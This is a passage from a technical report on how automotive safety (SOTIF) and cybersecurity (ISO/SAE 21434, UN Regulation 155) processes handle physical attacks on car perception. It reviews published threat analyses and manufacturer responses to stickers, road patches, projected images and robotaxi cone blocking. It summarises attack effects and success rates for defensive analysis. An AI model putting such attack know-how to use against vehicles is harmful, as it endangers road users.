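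The list does not mention sound, but it gives only examples. After public consultation, NHTSA changed one word in it, replacing the "or" before the last item with "and". The National Motor Freight Traffic Association had objected that with "or" a manufacturer might choose one attack and ignore the rest, and NHTSA agreed. The agency also describes the recommendation as part of risk assessment and refers to the ISO/SAE standard for the method, so in its view the TARA should cover modified road signs.

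In its voluntary guidance, NHTSA asks manufacturers only to "consider" the risks to sensors. It also recommends more generally that they remove or reduce any unreasonable risk to safety-critical systems and add layers of protection. NHTSA declined to refer to Regulation 155 because the United States does not belong to the agreement behind it and does not use type approval. Regulation 155 is binding on manufacturers that seek approval under it but, unlike the NHTSA guidance, does not name these attacks.

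Safety standards for automated driving differ on whether to include security. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), a framework for testing automated driving on limited-access highways, leaves out misuse and cybersecurity. BSI's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, a safety guide for level 3 and 4 systems, outlines cybersecurity considerations. The car does the driving at both levels, but at level 3 it may ask a person to take over.

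Two other safety documents are relevant to the software that interprets the road: ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and UL 4600, on safety cases for autonomous products, including self-driving cars. Both give a safety team reason to examine how a trained network responds to unusual images, whatever their source. A manufacturer that follows them still needs a security analysis to judge how easily someone could mount an attack.

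### The 2026 UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. There are two because the forum's members belong to two different agreements. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months to object to Regulation No. 185, so it cannot count as adopted before late January 2027.

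Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's review of the draft technical regulation, quotes requirements that concern the outcome of driving, regardless of its cause. The system must detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and its driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision". A car that followed a road patch into oncoming traffic would appear to breach these requirements whether a vandal or a repair crew had left the patch. Anyone who must demonstrate compliance therefore has a reason to consider the patch without first deciding whether it is a cybersecurity threat.

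How thoroughly they do so depends on the manufacturer. Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer could leave altered markings out of its argument about lane keeping, and the authority would then have to notice the omission.

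The draft also requires the car to record safety-related data and protect the record from unauthorised access or manipulation, but this safeguard would not reveal a false lane.

Guidance on reporting cybersecurity problems under the new rules is narrower. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to replace "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" with "any cybersecurity threat identified" to such a control unit. The new wording would cover threats that have not yet compromised the control unit, but it would still exclude a deceptive sign, which leaves the unit working as designed. The proposal would also require reports to align with Regulation 155 where that regulation applies, so a manufacturer that left perception attacks out of its risk assessment would probably leave them out of its reports too.

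The working group for the new rules may still change this. GlobalAutoRegs lists at least two further rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

### The case for security ownership

Other organisations besides NHTSA treat these attacks as a security matter. In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report from the EU's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's research centre, Dede, Hamon and colleagues give paint on the road and stickers on a stop sign as typical attacks, and note that such attacks may need no access to the car's internal systems. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls protection against altered signs and deceptive images fundamental to the cybersecurity of autonomous vehicles.

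The best reason for this view is that attackers adapt. After a manufacturer updates its software, an attacker can search for a new pattern, whereas a tyre mark doesn't change in response. Security teams already expect attackers to adapt, and Regulation 155 obliges manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current and respond to new attacks. If a manufacturer classifies the road patch only as a SOTIF problem, the patch may never appear in the documents that the cybersecurity authority examines.

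Security teams have few suitable tools. Dede and colleagues say that the industry has traditionally treated vehicle cybersecurity as the security of digital systems, and that AI components do not follow the same rules as ordinary software. For example, a security engineer could apply every mitigation in Annex 5 that involves keys, access or message checks without making a lane detector any harder to fool.

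### The case for SOTIF ownership

Most of the methods for improving the detector belong to the safety process. ISO 21448 addresses hazardous behaviour caused by, among other things, a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, and ISO adds that such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. SOTIF engineers can inject potential triggering conditions during testing, change what a sensor must be able to do, or restrict the function. They also monitor incidents in the field after vehicles are sold.

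This approach would treat malicious and accidental stains together. Safety engineers could test whether a car follows a false line without knowing whether the line was deliberate.

But a SOTIF team that took charge of the patch could easily underestimate the attack, because neither traffic statistics nor tests with random stains would reveal the danger of an optimised pattern. The team would therefore need to think like an attacker, and it has a reason not to do so because ISO excludes cybersecurity threats from SOTIF.

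### The case for shared ownership

Several of the texts suggest cooperation. NHTSA recommends an independent voice for cybersecurity in the vehicle safety design process. UNECE requires authorities to employ people with cybersecurity skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment, and a footnote gives ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and the predecessor of ISO 21448 as examples. Dede and colleagues want specialists in vehicles, machine learning and cybersecurity to work in the same team.

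Shared ownership fits the problem best, since the security team understands the attacker and the SOTIF team understands the function. But each team can assume that the other is doing the work, and none of these texts assigns responsibility for checking. A manufacturer could address this by requiring the security team to keep the attack in the TARA until the SOTIF team returns test results for it. The security team would specify what an attacker could plausibly place on the road, and the SOTIF team would test how the car responds. If researchers later published a more effective pattern, the security team would reopen the entry and request new tests.

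This arrangement needs no change to the standards, so it need not wait for the second edition of ISO/SAE 21434. On the timetable Krzeszewski gave in December 2025, that edition is unlikely before 2029, and it will still not include systems outside the vehicle.

The fixed scope does not have to exclude perception attacks. According to Cybellum's *ISO SAE 21434 FAQ*, the first edition covers relevant items inside the vehicle or on its perimeter, so it includes a camera but not the road in front of it. The working group also plans to clarify how items relate to external systems and to provide at least two examples of a TARA. If one example covered an altered road marking, analysts would learn which reading of integrity the group intends. ISO also lists ISO 21448 as due for revision, so its committee could define "cybersecurity threats" in the scope clause.

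## Three published analyses of attacks on perception

Under the current standards, two teams may both analyse an altered road marking, or neither may. Several researchers have analysed attacks on perception, and their findings depended heavily on where they started. One group started with the assets of a camera system, another started with a crash, and a doctoral student analysed the same software both ways.

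### A sticker as a threat to an asset

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines the HARA and the TARA in one workflow. The two analyses start from the same description of the item and then run in parallel. The item is a neural network in a car of automation level 3 or higher. It turns camera images into a list of objects for the car's planning software.

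The team organised both analyses around five weaknesses of neural networks. A network may perform poorly in unfamiliar scenes, need too much computing power, give no usable explanation of its decisions, detect physically impossible objects, or make large errors when its input changes slightly. For each weakness, the team considered how it could cause accidental failures and how an attacker might exploit it.

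The team named six assets but set three aside because these weaknesses do not directly affect them: the runtime environment, the configuration and calibration data, and the pipeline for training and updates. Each of the remaining three has at least one threat scenario in which the attacker changes only the scene:

| Asset | Example of a threat scenario | Feasibility, with the team's reason | Risk |
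|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data integrity | A crafted object in the scene adds malicious noise to the sensor data | Medium: physical access | High |
| Network behaviour | Rapid changes in the scene, such as flickering lights, slow perception down | Medium: hard to exploit | Medium |
| Perception outputs | A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium: needs physical proximity | High |

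The analysis includes the sticker because the team lists the network's output as an asset and, in effect, interprets integrity as accuracy. If the team had listed only code, keys and messages as assets, the analysis would have had no row for the sticker.

The entry for sensor data is less consistent. Its security goal is to prevent the injection or modification of sensor data, but a crafted object does neither. Authenticating the camera's images would meet the goal as written without stopping the attack.

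The HARA also lists crafted inputs as a hazard that nobody in the car can control, because a level 4 car has no driver to fall back on. They fit poorly there, because a HARA depends partly on how often a situation arises, which is a poor way to judge the likelihood of an attack. ISO 21448 would suit the network's sensitivity better, but Pavlitska and colleagues built their workflow from the HARA and the TARA because the main automotive standards require both analyses and set out their structure.

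The team rated the sticker's impact as high, because it could cause a crash, and its feasibility as medium. It gave a few words of reasoning for each rating and no calculation. This at least avoids the very low rating that the attack-vector method would give automatically, but the team did not say whether the feasibility rating was for someone who invents a pattern or someone who copies it. It also rated poisoning the training images as easier than the sticker attack. That is hard to accept without evidence, because few people can get images into a manufacturer's training data, while anyone can put a sticker on a van.

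Pavlitska and colleagues call this subjectivity the key limitation of their work, since the ratings come from their own judgement rather than from incident data or a wider panel of experts. Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025), in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, found that six of the seven steps in a standard TARA also depend on expert opinion. To address this, they propose an objectivity index, which averages four scores between 0 and 1 for certainty, peer review, use of measurable tools and impartiality. But the experts assign these scores themselves, so the index reflects how objective they believe they are.

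Field evidence would help more, but a high success rate is not enough. *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the University of California, points out that attackers may avoid even a very successful attack if it is conspicuous, expensive or hard to deploy.

Pavlitska and colleagues deliberately limited their workflow to cameras, so it doesn't cover lidar attacks. They also started from the network's weaknesses, so they had no reason to look at parts that act before the image reaches the network, such as a stabiliser that responds to sound.

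### One classifier analysed twice

In the Ford-sponsored dissertation *Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Ghosh (2024) makes a more direct comparison. He used first ISO/SAE 21434 and then STPA-Sec to analyse software that classifies objects in camera images.

STPA-Sec is the security version of system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a safety method. The analyst starts with losses to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then diagrams which parts of the system control which others, and looks for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, even if nothing has broken. According to *UniSTPA* (2025), Young and Leveson introduced STPA-Sec to bring information security into this process.

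For the ISO/SAE half, Ghosh listed seven assets: the camera's vision, the raw image, the image in transit, the computing hardware, the image-processing code, the classifier's code and the interface between the two programs. He used STRIDE to derive 23 threats to them. He mentions tape on a traffic sign only as an example of an attack that would score zero points for attack potential. The attack paths he gives for tampering with the camera's vision are a sticker on the lens and a remote attack on the camera's automatic controls, though the tape could have counted as tampering too.

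In the STPA-Sec half, his hazards included a car that fails to stop for an object in its path and one that reacts to an object that does not exist. He modelled the driving software as a set of services that exchange information, and added a category for physical things around the car. He then asked how each element's confidentiality, integrity or availability might fail. The integrity of an object on the road fails if it has an incorrect visual property, which led him to consider tape, paint and projected light.

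Each half produced scenarios that the other lacked:

| Scenario | ISO/SAE 21434 half | STPA-Sec half |
|---|---|---|
| Tape, paint or a mask on an object | Only as an example of an easy attack | Yes |
| Light projected onto an object | No | Yes |
| Physical damage to an object | No | Yes |
| Altered registry, the list through which software services find each other | No | Yes |
| Leak of camera images that contain personal data | Yes | No |

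The last row follows from Ghosh's list of losses, which included sales and intellectual property but not privacy. As a result, no hazard led him to the leaked images. An analyst can leave an item off a list of losses as easily as off a list of assets.

The taped sign may have come from the category for physical surroundings that Ghosh added himself, rather than from STPA-Sec. An asset-first analyst could add the same category. Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues (2018), in *Attacker model for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, count the visible traits of a road object, such as its colour and dimensions, among the assets of a perception system. Their model therefore includes an attacker who forges road markings or alters signs, called a "Ground Truth Falsifier".

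Ghosh answers that ISO/SAE 21434 is meant for a vehicle's electrical and electronic assets, not for things in its surroundings. An analyst using STPA-Sec can include the street in the diagram without going beyond the method's scope. This advantage is real but smaller than his comparison suggests.

Treating the sign as an element also avoids the dispute over what integrity means, because the altered sign has lost its integrity under either definition.

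STPA-Sec does not include a way to rate risks, so Ghosh combined the two methods. He finds causes with STPA-Sec, sorts them into attack classes with STRIDE and rates them with an extended version of the ISO/SAE method. One extension is a robustness factor, which makes an attack count as harder if the network has resisted similar attacks in tests. Another lowers the risk if the car can detect or control the attack:

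*R* = (1 + *I* · *F*) / (1 + *M*), where *M* = *C* + *D*.

*I* is impact, *F* is feasibility, *C* is controllability and *D* is detectability. *C* and *D* each range from 0 to 2. An attack with *I* · *F* = 4 has a risk of 5 if nobody can detect or control it, and a risk of 2.5 if *M* is 1.

The idea is reasonable, but some of the numbers are inconsistent. In the ISO/SAE half, Ghosh gives a lens-flare attack 34 points, which is very low feasibility on his scale, but enters it as medium. This raises its risk value from 1 to 4 where the impact is severe.

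The combined method has a bigger problem with impact, which Ghosh says ranges from 0 to 3. He computes it as severity times frequency, plus recovery time in months, plus financial loss in millions of dollars. With his crash data for pedestrians, from Michigan in December 2022, that gives

*I* = 1.298 × 0.0253 + 4.65 + 259.9 ≈ 264.6.

The financial term is so much larger than the others that the severity of the injuries has almost no effect on the result. Anyone using the formula would first have to rescale the terms. Benyahya and colleagues remark that Ghosh's approach complicates the risk calculation, which seems to understate the problem. Ghosh's lists of scenarios are more useful than his risk values.

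### From a missed pedestrian back to the sensors

Three years earlier, Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues, a team led from Mitsubishi Electric, had started from the hazard alone in *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021). They saw a gap between the standards. The preliminary version of ISO 21448 covered the limits of sensors but left out security, while ISO/SAE 21434 covered security but did not address specific threats such as sensor attacks. Shimizu, Mori and colleagues repeated the criticism in *Framework for Evaluating Sensor Attack Resistance* (2022), after both standards were finalized. The criticism of ISO/SAE 21434 is weaker than it sounds, because the standard sets out a process that does not name sensor attacks but does not exclude them either.

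The team analysed automatic emergency braking in a car with radar, cameras and lidar. It wrote five safety constraints, one of which requires the car to brake within a set time when an object ahead comes within a set distance. For each command in the system, it then asked whether it would be dangerous to give the command, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or apply it for too long or too short a time. The team identified 21 unsafe control actions, 14 of them related to emergency braking.

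Next, the team looked for how these actions could occur, using hint words such as "inadequate or missing feedback", and arrived at 15 hazard scenarios. Up to this point, the team had not considered attackers. It then collected published attacks on the three kinds of sensor, grouped them into 11 types by effect and linked them to the hazard scenarios, which produced 102 attack scenarios. In one, an adversarial patch stops the camera from detecting a pedestrian, so the car does not brake. In another, radar jamming has the same result.

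The team therefore got the missed pedestrian from the hazard analysis and the patch from the research literature. Its control diagram did not even show the sensors separately from the braking computer. The team does not mention attacks that aim sound at a camera's stabiliser, but an analyst who learned of them later could add them to an existing hazard scenario, because blurred images also cause missed pedestrians.

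*SoK* offers one way to depend less on known attacks. It traces how a wrong sensor reading passes from one driving module to the next and identifies 12 attack routes that earlier work had overlooked, several of which it confirms in experiments.

### What the jamming simulation showed

Shimizu and colleagues also built a simulator to test whether an attack would defeat the braking system. In their published scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind parked vehicles in front of a car travelling at 25 km/h. A jammer ahead of the car interferes with its radar.

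With radar alone, the car was more likely to hit the pedestrian when the jammer was closer or stronger. This is expected, so the result is mainly a check on the simulator. In a more informative run, the jammer was 30 metres away and as strong as the car's own radar. The radar did not detect the pedestrian until the car had almost reached them, and the car crashed. When the team added the camera's detections, the car stopped in time. The camera helped because the attacker had jammed only the radar, and none of the published runs attacked both sensors.

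The team also varied the tracking software, which accepts an object only if the sensors detect it at least *M* times in *N* measurements. There were fewer crashes with (*M*, *N*) = (2, 2) than with (9, 12), but the car sometimes braked too early. A simple calculation shows why. If each measurement detects an object with probability *q*, independently of the others, the software accepts the object within one window with probability

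P = Σ C(*N*, *k*) *q*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*−*k*</sup>, summed from *k* = *M* to *N*,

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* measurements from *N*. Suppose jamming reduces *q* for a real pedestrian to 0.5. The (2, 2) setting then accepts the pedestrian 25% of the time and the (9, 12) setting only 7%. For a false echo with *q* = 0.1, the figures are 1% and about one in six million.

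The stricter setting also takes longer, since it needs at least nine measurements before the car can brake. If the radar measured 20 times a second, the seven extra measurements would take 0.35 seconds, and a car at 25 km/h travels about 2.4 metres in that time.

In the 2022 follow-up, Shimizu and colleagues treat the early braking as a possible breach of another safety constraint, that the car must not brake when there is no risk of collision. The (2, 2) setting would presumably help an attacker who creates false objects, for the same reason that it helps against jamming. The team did not simulate that attack, so these results alone are not enough to choose a setting.

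Later work has built on this approach. *An Extended STAMP/STPA for Vehicle System Development* (Oba, Okamoto and colleagues, 2024) adapts STPA, which is based on the STAMP accident model, to meet ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 together, but it covers only safety. The closest successor is *自動車関連技術におけるセキュリティを考慮したSTAMP/STPA拡張手法の提案* (Mohri, Oba and colleagues, 2024), a Japanese technical report co-written by Shimizu. The group again used emergency braking as its example, derived safety and security scenarios separately, linked them and set priorities for simulation.

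Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, also analysed emergency braking, using a method that merges STPA with the HARA and the TARA. They draw a tree from each unsafe control action down to the components that could cause it. Below each component, they place the six STRIDE threats and a seventh branch for accidental failure, including design flaws. A sticker is hard to place in this tree because the camera has not failed and nobody has attacked it electronically. An analyst would have to call the network's sensitivity to it a design flaw or stretch one of the STRIDE categories.

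### Attacks that cross no listed interface

The road patch and the sound in the stabiliser both affect the car without using a connection that a network diagram would show. An analyst who starts with messages, code and hardware will probably miss both, much as the taped sign almost disappeared from Ghosh's asset analysis. Listing the neural network's output as an asset brings the patch into the analysis, but the standard's definitions do not require this. Marques and colleagues' database, which links STRIDE to their catalogue of attack patterns, does not solve the problem because it can only add threats to assets already listed.

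An analyst who starts from a hazard is less likely to overlook an attack's effect on perception. If a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, an obvious cause is that the camera missed the pedestrian, and the analyst can identify this without knowing the attack method or having a list of interfaces. Working out that sound can blur the camera's image still takes a specialist or a good library of published attacks, because nothing about a braking command suggests it.

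The hazard is also the more stable reference point when designs change. *UniSTPA* notes that existing STPA studies have focused on separate modules and have not fully analyzed end-to-end driving systems. Steering into oncoming traffic is just as dangerous in an end-to-end system, even if the system produces no object list to protect.

Hazards are therefore the better starting point for analysing physical attacks on perception, as long as the team keeps what it finds. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German study of an automated vehicle, used STPA to find triggering conditions and discarded any results irrelevant to SOTIF. A SOTIF team that excludes all deliberate attacks could find the road patch this way and then discard it.

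### The number of scenarios to assess

Starting from hazards has a reputation for producing more work, and the German study supports it. A single hazard led to 103 distinct loss scenarios. The researchers linked 55 of them to 18 triggering conditions, through as many as seven functional insufficiencies each, and left open whether the method would scale. But analyses that start from assets can also become very large:

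| Analysis | Starting point | What the researchers analysed | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlitska and colleagues | Assets | Camera perception | 10 threat scenarios, 9 of them rated |
| Ghosh, ISO/SAE 21434 half | Assets | Object classification | 23 threats |
| Ghosh, STPA-Sec half | Losses and hazards | Object classification | 27 causes, given as examples |
| Shimizu and colleagues | Hazards | Emergency braking | 102 attack scenarios |
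| Benyahya and colleagues | Assets | Main driving computer of a level 4 vehicle | 550 threats from a software tool, 40 after filtering |

These counts measure different things, so 102 attack scenarios do not necessarily take more work than 40 filtered threats. Only the two halves of Ghosh's analysis cover the same software, and they are nearly the same size. His 27 causes are only examples, so a full STPA-Sec analysis would be larger, but the comparison gives little reason to think that analyzing hazards must take several times as much work.

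Filtering a threat list can remove real threats. Benyahya and colleagues removed duplicates and any threat that existing security controls could adequately handle, which is sensible for forged messages. But a false road sign is also a kind of spoofing, and an analyst who assumes that message authentication prevents spoofing would delete false signs from the list, even though authentication doesn't stop them.

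Shimizu and colleagues' simulator supports 278 variations of standard emergency-braking tests. Combining each with all 102 attack scenarios would take 28,356 runs, even without varying the attacker's position or signal strength. Many of these combinations would be pointless, so the priorities that Mohri and colleagues add are useful. *SoK* also reports promising results from using language models to generate such analyses. That would make scenarios less work to write, but engineers would still have to test them.

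A manufacturer could reduce testing by grouping attacks according to their effects. Shimizu and colleagues sorted attacks into 11 types this way. If a patch, a bright lamp and a blurred image all make the camera miss a pedestrian for two seconds, one set of simulations can show whether the car still stops in all three cases.

The results could then go into an ordinary TARA. *Technical Report* (2022), on the threat analysis of service-oriented vehicle software, describes how to derive the list of assets from STPA loss scenarios. For emergency braking, this could put pedestrian detection on the list even if nobody had thought of it as an asset. The security team would still have to rate each attack's feasibility separately, because printing a patch takes far less effort than building a device to shake a camera with sound.

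## How manufacturers and operators have handled such attacks

A manufacturer's analysts will miss some attacks before a car goes on sale, whether they start from assets or from hazards. The manufacturer then learns of these attacks from a researcher or an incident on the road, and someone has to decide whether security or safety staff should handle the report.

### Two channels for a report

Under ISO/SAE 21434, security staff collect information about possible threats, including researchers' findings, and pick out what is relevant to their products. If they find a vulnerability in one of them, they have to manage its risk, for example with a software update. If an attacker may already have exploited it in the field, the company also begins an incident response, which covers the remedy, who is responsible for it and whom to inform.

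Clause 13 of ISO 21448 provides a second channel, field monitoring. Safety staff watch vehicles in use for hazardous behaviour and for triggering conditions that nobody had considered, and judge whether the risk is still acceptable. If it isn't, they can change or restrict the function without first finding a vulnerability.

An outside researcher will probably report an attack through the security channel. Mobileye, which supplies cameras and recognition software to many car makers, has a *Report a Vulnerability* page that asks for the affected products and versions, a description of the vulnerability and any known exploits. The product security team reviews the report. If that team decides that a misleading road sign doesn't exploit a vulnerability, safety engineers won't hear of it unless someone forwards the report.

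### Tesla's replies to Tencent

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies to three findings from 2019, including the stickers that led a car into the oncoming lane:

| Finding | What the attacker changed | Tesla's reply |
|---|---|---|
| An image turned on the automatic wipers | The scene: a television in front of the windscreen | Not a real-world situation, "nor is it a safety or security issue" |
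| Stickers led the car into the oncoming lane | The scene: the road surface | Not a real-world concern, because the driver can override Autopilot and should be ready to |
| A gamepad steered the car | The software in the Autopilot computer | Security updates in 2017 and 2018 had fixed the main vulnerability before the lab reported this research |

Tesla called only the gamepad attack a vulnerability and mentioned a fix only for it. In its reply about the stickers, Tesla didn't dispute that the car changed lanes. It relied on the driver to prevent harm, which is a safety argument, since a HARA also considers whether the driver can do so. A safety team would normally want evidence that drivers react in time, and Tesla gave none in its statement.

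Tesla also praised the lab's effort but said the report did not qualify for its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* quotes the refusal but gives no reason for it. Tesla may have considered road stickers outside the programme, or it may have refused because it had already fixed the gamepad flaw.

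### A strip of tape and a projected pedestrian

Later in 2019, the security company McAfee reported a simpler attack to Tesla and Mobileye. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes how two inches of black tape on the 3 of a 35 mph sign made the Mobileye camera in two 2016 Teslas read 85. According to Beene's *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (2020), the car then accelerated, but only if the driver had switched on cruise control in a certain sequence. The driver slowed the car safely.

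Both companies thanked McAfee, and neither announced plans to fix the existing system. Mobileye said that newer versions of its camera could handle the altered signs, and McAfee did not find the weakness when it tested the latest one. The older cars remained vulnerable, whereas the network attack on the Jeep had led to a recall.

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, used light instead of tape. They projected images onto the road and other surfaces, or hid them in advertisements on a digital billboard, to test whether driver-assistance systems would treat them as real objects. A Tesla Model X braked suddenly for a projected person and veered towards the oncoming lane when the team projected false lane lines. An image had to appear for only 0.42 seconds to affect the Tesla and 0.125 seconds to affect a Mobileye 630, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January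 2021)* (2021).

The team contacted both companies through their bug bounty programmes between May and October 2019. Their replies are known only from the researchers' account in Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*. Mobileye reportedly found "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw", saying that its system had detected an image of a sign and was right to accept it.

That reply, which recognises neither a vulnerability nor a flaw, leaves the security team nothing to manage and the safety team nothing to correct. But a sign reader that accepts any picture of a sign could have an insufficiency of specification if nobody required it to tell real signs from projected ones. The researchers agreed with Mobileye that the attack was not a security vulnerability, but called it a fundamental flaw in how such systems detect objects. That makes it a natural case for SOTIF, even though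 they had reported it to the security programmes.

Tesla reportedly declined to comment because the researchers had switched on an experimental stop-sign function in their car. The researchers answered that this change did not affect the braking or steering, and they left the stop-sign demonstration out of their paper. Slashdot's *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot* quotes a later reply in which Tesla said that Autopilot was only for fully attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel.

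### What companies did after disclosure

Sato and colleagues got a better response to their road patch. UC Irvine's *Computer Science Team Presents Research* says that they informed 13 companies developing automated lane centring, and that ten had replied and begun investigations by the team's conference talk in August 2021. This is the clearest sign that manufacturers take such attacks seriously, but it does not show that any of them fixed the problem, and the university does not say which department in each company handled the investigation.

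Wang and colleagues likewise reported their results to the makers of all four cars in their sign study, including the maker of the car that two of the stickers fooled. They report no replies. They also withheld the brands, so an owner cannot find out whether a later update solved the problem.

Public replies are limited evidence of how companies handle attacks. A press office can dismiss an attack while engineers work on it, and a company that promises to investigate may change nothing. Nassi's team said that Tesla's experimental stop-sign code had since disappeared from the firmware, but their account doesn't establish why. The replies do show which arguments companies are willing to make in public, and Tesla and Mobileye both referred to the human driver in theirs.

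### Traffic cones and robotaxis

People have interfered with driverless robotaxis on public streets. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the activist group Safe Street Rebel stopped cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes two people who put a cone on a car, checked that nobody was inside and left. The car flashed its lights and stayed where it was. The group had done this dozens of times within a few months, without touching any electronics.

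The cone is a borderline case of a physical perception attack, because the car may correctly recognise a real cone. In an NPR report published by KQED, neither company explained why cones disabled the cars, and Waymo disputed the activists' explanation. Passengers could not use the car whatever the mechanism, so a security analyst could list the driving function as an asset that had lost its availability, while a SOTIF analyst could treat the cone as a triggering condition for an overly cautious function. Ziwen Wan, a UC Irvine researcher who had studied open-source data but not Waymo's or Cruise's software, told NPR that conservative programming can make a car halt abruptly or stop in the middle of the road even when it could safely continue.

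Waymo publicly called the protest vandalism, using neither category, and said it would notify law enforcement, according to The Drive's *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*. Cruise's statement in KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* emphasised its free rides for late-night workers. California's regulators made decisions about both companies that summer for other reasons. A state commission allowed them to carry passengers at all hours, and the Department of Motor Vehicles made Cruise halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. KQED mentions no regulatory action over the cones.

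A similar case began in Denver in September 2026, when a man started blocking Waymo cars with his own car and traffic cones and throwing eggs at them. Stumpf reports about 30 incidents in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. Waymo again called it vandalism, but the district attorney's office saw no crime because there was no damage. According to Tangermann (2026) in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, the office was still collecting evidence of possible damage and looking for a legal way to stop him. In July 2026, Los Angeles police arrested a man for allegedly attacking a Waymo in the street, and he faced possible vandalism charges, according to *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026).

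When robotaxis misjudged a road with no attacker involved, the error was handled differently, as a safety matter from the start. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a Waymo recall after several cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. If a prankster had moved the barriers, the same error might have gone to the police instead, although the cars would have needed the same correction.

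Stumpf also links to a report of another Waymo recall, over the cars' difficulty with human instructions. Fixing that could affect security, because a car that follows directions more readily may also obey a stranger holding a sign.

### The case for leaving it to drivers and the police

Manufacturers can reasonably argue that these attacks are a minor concern. After McAfee altered a speed limit sign with tape, Mobileye said that such a change can fool human drivers too. This is fair for some attacks, since a person may make the same mistake as a car if someone removes a stop sign or puts up a good forgery. Many people who saw McAfee's sign did not notice the alteration.

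But a driver could overlook the tape without reading the sign as 85, and would have good reason to doubt such a limit on a 35 mph road. Ben-Gurion University's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot* says that most of the projected images would not have fooled a typical driver. Mobileye's argument works for forgeries that deceive both people and cars, but it is much weaker for patterns that an attacker has designed to exploit the differences between human and machine vision.

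Tampering with signs and road markings is also generally a crime, and the threat of arrest will deter some people. However, breaking into a car's network is a crime too, and security analysts still include forged messages in a TARA. An attacker also doesn't need to stay long at the scene. Sato and colleagues estimated that two people could lay each piece of an eight-piece road patch in five to ten seconds, or the whole patch in at most 80 seconds. The eight-piece patch still succeeded in 93.8% of cases. A projected image disappears without leaving the physical evidence that a sticker does. The Denver prosecutors' emphasis on damage suggests a further difficulty, since light aimed at a sensor may damage nothing until the car crashes.

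The manufacturers' strongest argument is that a driver supervises the car, and the driver in McAfee's test did slow it down. But the driver has to notice the problem in time. When the collision warning sounded in the Camry tests, the car was on average less than 6 metres from the obstacle, and at that speed it travels about 31 metres before a driver reacts. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the phantom researchers, replied to Tesla that people do not always watch the road while using Autopilot.

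This argument fails for driverless cars. Steve Povolny, McAfee's head of threat research, said in 2020 that attackers would probably not bother with such signs until cars were truly autonomous. Waymo's cars have now driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, so his reassurance no longer applies to robotaxis.

Manufacturers of driverless cars have to rely on other protection. Mobileye said in 2020 that autonomous vehicles would check their cameras against maps and other data. Sato and colleagues note that highly automated cars already used detailed maps and lidar. A car with a reliable map of speed limits should reject the taped 85. Cars with drivers often lack this check. Wang and colleagues considered 13 brands that offered sign recognition and, for 12 of them, found no evidence that it used anything besides the camera. But a map made in advance cannot show that a road crew closed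 a ramp last night, so the car has to rely on its sensors there, and an attacker could choose such a place.

If a driverless car's sources of information disagree, it can slow down or stop. That may prevent a collision, but it also lets anyone with a traffic cone immobilise the car, and the passenger cannot drive it away. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that one Waymo passenger was left helpless and in grave danger while vandals attacked the car. Manufacturers that treat stopping as the safe response therefore have to consider who might want the car to stop, and where.

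## Existing assurance argument patterns applied to an altered road marking

In an assurance case, Tesla's reply that drivers can override Autopilot would be either a claim that needs support or an explicit assumption. Engineers often build such cases from argument patterns, which are templates with placeholders, so the pattern influences which claims they consider.

Suppose someone alters a road marking so that a car's lane-keeping system steers it out of its lane. If a pattern covers this attack, one of its nodes will concern the marking, and the manufacturer or a supplier will have to produce evidence for that node. Nobody designed the published patterns for this attack, so applying them takes some interpretation.

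### A security case built from assets

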